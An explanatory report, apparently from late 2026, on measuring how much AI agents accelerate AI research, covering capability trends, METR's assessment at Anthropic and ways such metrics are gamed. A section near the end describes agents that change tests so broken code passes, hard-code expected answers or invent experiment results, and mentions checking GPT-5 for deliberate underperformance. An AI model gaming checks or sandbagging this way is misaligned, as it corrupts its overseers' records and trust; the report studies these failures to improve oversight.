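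Even with more data, the results still depend on the choice of models and method. METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, but the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models.

Outsiders can make a cruder check with public scores. Anthropic's scores on the ECI rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 14.7 points a year. They then rose to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. The second rate is 1.5 times the first, though two scores four months apart are weak evidence of a new trend.

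### An earlier acceleration

AI progress had already accelerated once before agents did much of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and tested how well each predicted scores over the following six months. The curves included a single straight line, two separate lines and several that become steadily steeper. A company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the gaps between releases filled in and reached the same main conclusions.

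Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for those three was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. In a September update, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 ECI points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones.

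The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. AI was then writing only a small share of the code at Anthropic, and probably did not yet speed up research much elsewhere either. A new way of training and using models explains the faster progress much better than automated research does. A doubling in the rate of progress can therefore have causes other than automated research, so a developer should check whether a new method arrived at about the same time.

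Epoch AI can't tell which part of the new method mattered. Developers also began using more inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months. Several of the steadily steepening curves fit almost as well as the two lines, so the data do not rule out a gradual acceleration.

The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Developers have not focused their training on such conditions, which may explain why progress on this benchmark did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a change.

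### The frontier in late 2026

By November 2026, the best models were again ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to November 9, gives a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on November 9. That score is about five months ahead of the line and at the top of the interval. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Two companies reaching that level is better evidence of a faster trend than one unusual model.

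How much faster the frontier is rising depends on revisions to the index. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so the frontier apparently rose 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 points a year, twice the earlier trend. But adding new models and benchmarks can change old scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, while the November newsletter gave it 169. If Fable 5's score also rose by three points, the rate since June would be about 20 points a year, or 1.5 times the earlier trend. The scores used to calculate a slope should therefore all come from the same version of the index.

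### Easy tests and targeted training

Benchmarks become much less useful once models do well on them, so progress can become harder to measure just as it speeds up. In the example with a equal to 0.1, a five-point gain in ability raises a model's score from 50% to 62% on a test that matches its ability. On a test 20 points easier, the same gain raises the score only from 88% to 92%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty in the model's score.

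A fault in a single test can also distort a trend. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the results had depended on which processor each run used. When it repeated the test on one fixed setup, Claude Opus 4.5's speedup stayed at about 16.5 times, but Mythos Preview's rose from 42 to 61 times. Mythos Preview's speedup was therefore 3.7 times Opus 4.5's, rather than the 2.6 times measured earlier.

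Developers can also raise an index by training for the kinds of task it contains. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These tasks are therefore easy to train for with reinforcement learning, and progress on work that is harder to check may have been slower. The mix of tests can also change which model is ahead. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Todd would give more weight to Anthropic's index when judging effects on AI research, because he thinks it probably contains more agent and coding tasks.

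Giving models actual tasks from a job can test whether gains on an index carry over to real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A developer could keep a similar set of research tasks private and have people grade each new model's work without knowing which model produced it.

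### Unreleased models and the delay before results

A company's public models can lag well behind its best one. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it conceded that the model trailed Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) says Mythos Preview was available only to selected companies. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 on the ECI, four points below the industry trend. Anthropic would have seemed behind to anyone judging it by its public models, although it already had a model well ahead of its own trend.

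A change in the delay before release can also look like a change in the pace of research. Suppose a company releases models six months after finishing them and shortens this delay to three months over a year. Its public models will improve by 15 months' worth of progress in 12 months, a ratio of 1.25, even if its research has not sped up. A developer can avoid this by dating each model from the end of training and including the ones it never released.

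Internal scores also lag behind changes in the pace of research. Suppose AI doubled that pace at a company in January, and new ideas took six months to reach a finished model. The index would show no change until July. If the company's models had been improving at Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year, their scores would then rise above the trend by about 1.1 points a month, and the gap would take another three or four months to exceed the four-point margin of error on a single score. The company could not be confident of the acceleration until about October, when its researchers would probably be using much more capable models than the ones that had caused it.

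## Working out how much of an acceleration is due to AI

A developer that is confident its models are improving faster still has to find out why. It may have hired more researchers, found a better training method or started buying chips faster at the same time as its AI agents took over more of the research. The cause affects what is likely to happen next. A new training method gives a large gain once, and no company can keep speeding up its chip purchases forever, but AI that helps build better AI could keep adding to the acceleration.

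The causes also affect each other. As Todd points out, more revenue from AI means more money for compute. Compute bought this way speeds up research, but the gain doesn't count towards the research speedup factor, because that factor measures the speedup with other inputs unchanged.

### Measuring the other causes first

A developer can estimate AI's part in five steps:

1. Fix a break date and measure the rate of progress before and after it.
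2. Measure how fast each input grew in both periods, including training compute, compute for experiments and the number of researchers.
3. List any unusually important new methods, and train small models with and without each one to see how much it contributed.
4. Estimate how much these changes should have sped up progress, and subtract that from the acceleration to get the remainder.
5. Compare the remainder with direct evidence about AI, such as trials, surveys and records of which improvements the agents worked on.

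In the second step, an input can explain an acceleration only if its growth rate changed. If training compute tripled every year before the break and still does, larger training runs explain none of the company's acceleration, even though they account for much of its progress.

Suppose a developer's effective compute used to double three times a year, once through larger training runs and twice through better algorithms, and now doubles six times a year. Training compute now doubles 1.5 times a year, which accounts for half a doubling of the increase. Tests on small models suggest that a new training method contributed one more doubling. Over the year, the developer also had 44% more researchers and 25% more compute for experiments than it would have had at its old growth rates.

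If researchers lose productivity when they work in parallel, with λ = 0.5, then 44% more of them provide 20% more effective labour. Greenblatt's equation gives the effect on algorithmic progress:

1.2^0.55 × 1.25^0.45 ≈ 1.22

The old two doublings a year from algorithms should therefore have become about 2.4.

| Cause | Extra doublings a year |
|---|---|
| Faster growth of training runs | 0.5 |
| New training method | 1.0 |
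| More researchers and experiments | 0.4 |
| Remainder | 1.1 |
| Whole acceleration | 3.0 |

The remainder is just over a third of the acceleration. For AI to explain all of it, researcher uplift would have to be about 1.9 times what it was before the break. If the company's trials and surveys suggest that uplift grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6, AI would explain 0.4 to 0.7 doublings, and the rest would still have no known cause.

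### Why a remainder is not proof

Every error in the other figures ends up in the remainder. If the developer's true pace after the break was five doublings a year rather than six, the slope ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, which is a modest error for a capability index, but the remainder almost disappears. The remainder also includes unmeasured causes, such as better training data, unusually talented new staff, ideas from competitors' papers and training aimed at the benchmarks.

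The remainder can also leave out some of AI's effect. If agents found the new training method a year before people would have, the doubling it produced is also due to AI, and AI could account for more than two thirds of the acceleration. The same records are therefore consistent with AI having almost no effect or a very large one.

The timing of an acceleration and the kinds of research that sped up can rule out some explanations. If agents caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up some months after staff began using better agents, and the kinds of research that agents do most should have sped up most. The acceleration that Epoch AI found around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024 fails the timing test, because agents were doing little research then.

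An experiment would give better evidence. A developer could give a randomly chosen half of its teams access to each new internal model two months before the others, then compare how many improvements each half contributes to the next core training run. Hiring, chip purchases and new methods would affect both halves about equally. But two months may be too short for a clear difference, and ideas would spread between teams, so the experiment would probably understate the effect.

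### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to answer the question for a real company. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe its two main questions: whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster, and how much of the change was due to AI. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself.)

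METR had more access than it had expected, but it worked from records and interviews. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. It saw their benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Those dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which avoids errors from changes in the delay before release.

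Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

| Analysis of Anthropic's capability index | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
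| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4x |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so a reader can't dismiss the 1.1 as the result of an obviously worse method. According to METR, the 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the main estimate would be too high.

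The choice of baseline also matters. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If it was a fifth slower than normal, a ratio of 1.9 would mean it is now progressing only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. Several accounts describe the baseline loosely. Cotra gives it as the previous twelve months, while METR's began in March 2024.

### Why METR thinks AI caused most of it

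METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new methods or better data could still have contributed, and METR thought such factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, though they could each be right about their own teams. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

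The main cause of an acceleration can change while the pace stays the same. New researchers might double a company's pace for a few months by fixing its most obvious problems. As those problems run out, the pace would fall unless something else, such as better agents, compensated. AI's share of the current acceleration can therefore be higher than its share of the whole year's extra progress. For example, if the pace was double throughout the year and AI's share of the increase rose steadily from 40% to 80%, AI caused about 60% of the year's extra progress.

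If the pace of research doubles from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8, and the company would be at 1.2 without it. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast, not twice as fast. The table applies the same calculation to the rates that would not have surprised METR.

| Pace compared with the baseline | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
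|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.14x | 3x |

The full research speedup factor would be higher if AI was already helping during the baseline period.

Percentages like these can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose AI and extra compute each made research 1.41 times as fast, and together they doubled its pace. Removing either one would eliminate 59% of the increase, and the two percentages add up to 118% because each factor makes the other more valuable. A developer that publishes a percentage should therefore say whether it means the part of the increase that would be lost without AI or one of several shares that must add up to 100%.

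### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on redacted information. It could also list important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, that evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also redacted.

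The public reasoning therefore stops at the fourth step of the procedure. Readers can see that progress sped up and that METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but they can't see most of the evidence it used to divide the rest between AI and other causes.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map". METR reported Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

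The reason is plausible, because competitors could learn which methods to copy from an estimate of how much each new method improved training. It is weaker for figures that reveal no method, such as the share of recent improvements to which agents made an essential contribution. Anthropic could also publish some of the evidence after a year, when competitors would gain less from it.

### How much to rely on METR's conclusions

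METR saw the redacted material, but readers could not check it. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, so readers mainly have to decide whether to trust its judgement and honesty. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

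These pressures are real, but it is not clear that they would push the estimate up. A high figure might have impressed investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but it also brought the company closer to its own safety threshold. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. If a company moves compute for experiments from safety research to capabilities, its models may improve faster even though its total compute and its use of AI are growing as before. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this, but the check would have helped to rule it out.

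The three main conclusions deserve different amounts of trust. Anthropic's faster progress on well-specified tasks is well supported because public scores also point that way, although they don't establish a doubling. The finding about training compute depends on METR's honesty and competence but requires little interpretation, since a company's records show how much compute its training runs used. AI's 80% share requires much more interpretation. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Publishing all the evidence might therefore have left outsiders just as divided.

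Readers can reasonably take METR's word that AI probably caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, but the 80% figure is too uncertain for deciding whether a company has crossed a precise threshold. A second group of evaluators could help by estimating AI's share from the same records before seeing METR's answer. If that group arrived at 40%, readers would learn how much the result depends on who makes the judgement.

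### How people responded

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She found her estimate of a roughly tenfold labour acceleration surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speedup at about twelvefold.

That agreement is weak evidence. The 12 comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff were estimating how much faster they did their own work, and that speedup can far exceed the gain in value. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on her allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Without that allowance, an AI effect of 1.67 requires a labour acceleration of only about 3.5 under Greenblatt's equation, slightly below Cotra's initial range of four to nine.

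Her argument that a faster pace can't last without faster growth in research effort is more useful for attributing an acceleration to AI. A single new method or a burst of hiring raises the pace only for a while. If the pace stays high while compute and staff grow at their old rates, something else must be making research effort grow faster, and AI is the obvious candidate. This argument gets stronger the longer the faster pace lasts, but METR had only about a year of faster progress to examine.

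According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central guesses imply a factor of 1.67, well above that range, though its low case implies 1.23, which is within it. Someone who shared Greenblatt's expectation should therefore raise their estimate, but could still reasonably end up below 1.67.

Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speedup of 1.5 or more, and one for a Haiku model had reported about 1.7. He also thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate, as someone looking only at public models could claim. These scores show that the faster pace has lasted, but not that AI caused it.

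A later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes many people reconsidering their forecasts because of the assessment. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines dramatically. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive that year.

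METR cautions that the baseline may have been slow, that many of the benchmarks have become too easy, and that the results may not extend to "messy" work that is hard to define or grade. Brinsa adds that quicker experiments may still have to wait for a training run or produce nothing worth keeping. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of research in general, but weaker reasons to doubt that it is helping at all, since they don't explain why progress on the tests sped up without faster growth in training compute.

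Anthropic's account is close to METR's but less precise. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that handing more of its AI development to AI systems was speeding up its work, and that AI able to build its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He was unsure even though he could see the redacted evidence, which is another reason to treat the 80% as a rough guess.

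## How the metrics can be gamed or misreported

When people who have seen the evidence disagree about how much AI speeds up research, a developer has a lot of room to choose which figure to publish and can mislead readers without reporting anything false. Its staff and its agents can also distort the records behind the figure.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly, to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this can happen, and all of them apply to metrics of AI research:

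- Choosing the highest of several noisy figures tends to pick one with a large error in its favour. A company that tries five trend lines and publishes the steepest will usually overstate its progress.
- A relationship may hold only within the usual range. Merged code was a rough guide to an engineer's useful work when people typed it by hand, but it is a much worse guide at eight times the old output.
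- Changing the measure may not change what it stands for. Questions in a help channel become rarer when agents get better at fixing problems, but closing the channel would also reduce the number of questions and would help nobody.
- People may manipulate the measure on purpose, for example by leaving agents running overnight to raise their token counts.

Only deliberate manipulation requires bad intent.

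A measure can also be useful for research but unsuitable as a rule. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies commit to limits based partly on loss, and pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One risk is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could put more effort into that stage and keep improving its models while staying within the loss limit.

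### Reasons to report a high or a low figure

Reporting a high speedup can help an AI developer impress investors, attract recruits and advertise its coding agents. Reporting a low one can keep it under a safety threshold, reassure regulators and hide a lead from competitors. The same company may have reasons for both, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026, when it had a share sale ahead and was close to its own safety threshold. Chan and Huamani report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling on the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid acceleration would support that argument.

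The likely direction of bias therefore depends on what a company uses the figure for. A productivity gain in an advertisement for a coding agent is more likely to be too high, while a speedup in a document explaining why a model has not crossed a threshold is more likely to be too low. A company might tell customers that its researchers are four times as productive and tell a regulator that its progress is less than twice as fast. Both can be true, since Greenblatt's equation converts a fourfold labour acceleration into 1.75 times the overall progress. But the company should publish the conversion it used so that readers can check whether it applied the same standard to both figures.

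### Choices that move a figure

Most of these choices are easy to defend individually.

| Metric | Choice that usually raises it | Choice that usually lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over a baseline | Comparing with a slow period | Comparing with a fast period, or one when AI already helped |
| Capability trend | Including strong unreleased models | Including only public models |
| Agent-workdays per researcher | Dividing by active users | Dividing by all research staff |
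| AI's share of code | Including scripts and experimental code | Counting only production code |
| Staff-reported uplift | Asking heavy users and reporting the mean | Asking everyone and reporting the median |
| Agents' success rate | Leaving out uncertain tasks | Counting them as failures |
| Review ratio | Counting every approval as a review | Counting only changes that someone read in full |
| Internal inference share | Including attempts generated for reinforcement learning | Counting those attempts as training |

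The choice of baseline period can greatly change the reported speedup. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. A company that had matched that trend and then doubled its pace could report a speedup of 2 relative to the later period or 3.8 relative to the earlier one. Even a careful evaluator can use more than one baseline. METR's main estimate for Anthropic compares recent progress with a period starting in March 2024, but Chan and Huamani quote another METR comparison that starts in October 2023.

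Anthropic's threshold requires a comparison with the fastest pace it sustained over an extended period before AI contributed much. This stops the company from exaggerating its acceleration by choosing a slow baseline. It does less to prevent understatement, because a company that wanted to stay under the threshold could choose an unusually fast period from its past as the baseline.

Adding or removing a few models can change the reported acceleration as much as the choice of baseline. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the calculation includes its newer internal models. A company has a fair reason to leave out a model it is still testing, but if it keeps its strongest models for internal use, leaving them out hides the systems its own researchers rely on.

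Timing matters most when a metric is changing quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used four times as much AI in October 2026 as in mid-August, so a six-month average would be far below the latest level. A survey taken the week after a new model arrives may reflect staff excitement more than lasting gains. A company can also truthfully report in August that July's models are below a threshold, even though its staff may already be using better ones.

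Compute allocation is one of the three measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026 to help the public follow the pace of AI development. A company can change its reported allocation by relabeling computing jobs, without changing what its chips do. If research agents use 10% of a company's compute and reinforcement learning uses another 20% to generate attempts, the company could report its internal inference share as 10% or 30%, depending on whether it counts those attempts as inference. The split between safety and capabilities research has the same problem. A training run that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, because the model becomes easier to control, or as capabilities work, because it becomes more useful.

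Commentators can choose which estimate to emphasise. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's jump in April 2026. Scores read off Anthropic's chart suggest a gain that would previously have taken about six months. Multiplying two months by the higher of Anthropic's published slope ratios gives 8.6 months, and the title is based on this figure.

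### One set of scores and two speedups

Suppose a company's best models gained 25 points on a capability index in 2024, 20 in 2025, 14 in the first half of 2026 and 21 in the second half. How much faster is the company improving its models?

| Baseline | All of 2026 (35 points a year) | Second half of 2026 (42 points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (25 points a year) | 1.40x | 1.68x |
| 2024 and 2025 (22.5 points a year) | 1.56x | 1.87x |
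| 2025 (20 points a year) | 1.75x | 2.10x |

The company could make a defensible argument for either figure. It could justify 1.4 by arguing that 2024 is a cleaner baseline because AI already helped its researchers in 2025, and that a full year of recent data is less noisy than half a year. It could justify 2.1 by arguing that 2025 is the most recent year before the change, and that readers want to know the current pace.

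Rounding also gives the company a choice in how it describes a result. Four of the six results, from 1.56 to 1.87, are below 2 but round to 2. With any of these, the company could leave a safety regulator and an investor with different impressions of the same number by telling the regulator that its rate of progress had not yet doubled and the investor that it was improving its models about twice as fast.

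### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Wording of this kind was central to a dispute over Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated Anthropic's claim that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and said it saw signs of acceleration in automated research.

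METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

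The dispute was about how close the company was to its early-warning threshold, which METR thought it might already have crossed, and how much of its uncertainty the company should have made public. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

Anthropic's sentence accurately described its central estimate, but "not yet" sounds like a settled fact. Suppose the central estimate was 1.95, with a 90% chance that the true speedup was between about 1.5 and 2.5. The chance of a speedup above 2 would then be about 43%. Anthropic would have put the chance somewhat lower, because it thought its estimate was probably too high, but a reader of the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect that the chance was close to 50%. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's later assessment to avoid helping competitors, but it is hard to see how "just under 2, and possibly more" would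 have helped them.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October does not show that the August claim was false. METR compared models from later months with an earlier period, while the August claim, as Benzinga describes it, compared Anthropic's work with the same work done without AI. The private version is much better evidence because it contains what Anthropic believed at the time.

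Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings on the day they came out. Sam McCandlish's later remarks, as Brinsa reports them, address the redactions and the size of the speedup but not the wording of the August report.

None of this proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR found the difference because Anthropic gave it the private version, and somebody may have just shortened a careful paragraph too much. But Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and METR (2026) also objected that the company had not considered that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In both reports, the faults made the company look further from danger than its evidence justified. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but they are a good reason to check the next report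 for errors in the same direction.

### Staff who run up their token counts

Employees can distort a figure before it reaches the people who publish it. In early 2026, an employee at Meta built an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by the number of AI tokens they used. Some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers. The Decoder reports that the ranked employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average if that figure covers the same 30 days.

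The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies who deliberately used up tokens because they treated usage metrics as targets. The practice became common enough to get a name, "tokenmaxxing". Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks through the company's internal AI tool to climb a leaderboard. A senior vice-president reportedly asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of using it.

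Accounts differ on how the rankings ended. Meta told Fortune (2026) in April that the employee who built Claudeonomics had taken it down voluntarily, and a notice on the page said the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a report that Meta and Amazon had scrapped their tracking after employees used AI for useless tasks. Meta reportedly kept a separate official dashboard for its software engineers, so it may not have stopped measuring tokens altogether.

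DORA, the Google research team behind the DORA measures, argues that leaderboards can encourage hesitant developers to try new tools, and that a team can't benefit from AI it never uses. A company could reasonably count tokens for a few months to see whether people had started using agents. But the count becomes a poor measure of AI labour once people expect it to affect their reputation or pay.

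These reports concern large workforces, not research teams at Anthropic or OpenAI, and they don't show that researchers there inflate their usage. But a few people could distort a company's total. Suppose 100 researchers average 5.7 agent-workdays a day, OpenAI's figure for October. If five of them each left ten extra agents running around the clock, they would add 150 agent-workdays a day and raise the average by 26%, while the median would hardly change.

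### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Agents can inflate a figure too. An agent that can't fix a program may change the test so that the broken program passes, or write code that returns the expected answer without doing the calculation. If the developer judges success by the test or by the agent's own summary, it will record the cheat as completed work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not lowering its scores by underperforming on purpose.

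How much cheating inflates a success rate depends on how many cheats go undetected. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026. If 10% of those successes were undetected cheats, the true rate would be about 41%. Undetected cheating distorts a trend less if it makes up a constant share of successes. If that share was 10% in both March and October, OpenAI would still be right that the rate had doubled from 23%. If it rose from 2% to 10%, the true rate would have grown by a factor of about 1.8.

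The amount of cheating will probably change from one model to the next, because reinforcement learning rewards attempts that pass a check and so can teach a model to exploit flaws in the check. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks and cheats undetected on two others, while a new one solves the same 40 and cheats undetected on ten others. The measured success rate rises from 42% to 50%, but the new model is no more useful. It may be worse, because researchers will have to find and undo eight more false results.

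Cheating can inflate other metrics as well. If an agent invents the result of an experiment, the team may run ten more experiments to follow it up, which raises the experiment count. A researcher may also report a large time saving in a survey and discover a week later that the work was worthless.

### Defences and what they cost

A developer can make most of these distortions harder, though each defence takes time or gives something away.

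| Weakness | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a baseline or denominator after seeing the results | Fix and publish definitions in advance | Definitions become outdated |
| Inflating one number, such as tokens | Pair it with a measure that the inflation would not raise | More data to collect, and slower answers |
| Averages or vague wording that hide variation and uncertainty | Publish distributions | Less privacy for staff and the company |
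| Cheats counted as successes | Have experts audit a random sample | Many hours of skilled work |
| Selective reporting | Give outsiders access to the raw data | Security risks, time and disputes over redaction |

In the example with six possible speedups, a company that had promised to compare the latest full year with 2024 and 2025 combined would have to report 1.56. If it later found a better method, it could publish the old and new figures together for a year. Greenblatt has asked Anthropic for definitions this precise, and for the views of senior staff stated in the same terms. In the same Redwood Research post, he suggests that outsiders should ideally run the staff surveys. He adds that Anthropic could reasonably leave out the answers if it thinks they aren't very informative.

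It makes sense to report token use alongside the number of improvements that teams adopt. If token use triples and adopted improvements stay flat, either the extra use is unproductive or the research has not finished yet. The company may need several months to tell which. Not ranking individuals by token use can reduce the temptation to inflate it, but the company then loses an easy way to encourage reluctant staff to use AI.

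A distribution can describe a group of people or the uncertainty in one estimate. The spread of token use across researchers would reveal that five of them had ten idle agents each, though in a small team it might also identify them. For a speedup near a threshold, a developer could publish its central estimate and the probability that the true speedup is above the threshold. That would have prevented most of the dispute over the August report. The developer would also have to decide in advance how high that probability must be before its extra safety measures begin.

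An audit for cheating needs a fairly large sample. If an expert checks 200 recorded successes and finds ten cheats, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. Checking that many takes the expert five working weeks at an hour per task, and the expert will still miss the best-hidden cheats.

Giving outside evaluators the raw data is the most general defence, because they can then test other baselines, denominators and labels. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with a small group, such as auditors or government officials. Amodei has called for external evaluators inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported evaluators with employee-like access. An easier option is to have the company answer detailed questions. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made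 METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though this method depends on the company answering honestly.

The terms of a reviewer's access matter as much as the amount. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change, but a company with a veto could publish only the reviews it liked. For the assessment of research acceleration, METR had much more data and could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

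## Comparing figures across developers

Even accurate figures can mislead readers who use them to compare companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published numbers on how much AI helps their staff, but they cover different people, work and dates.

| Figure | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
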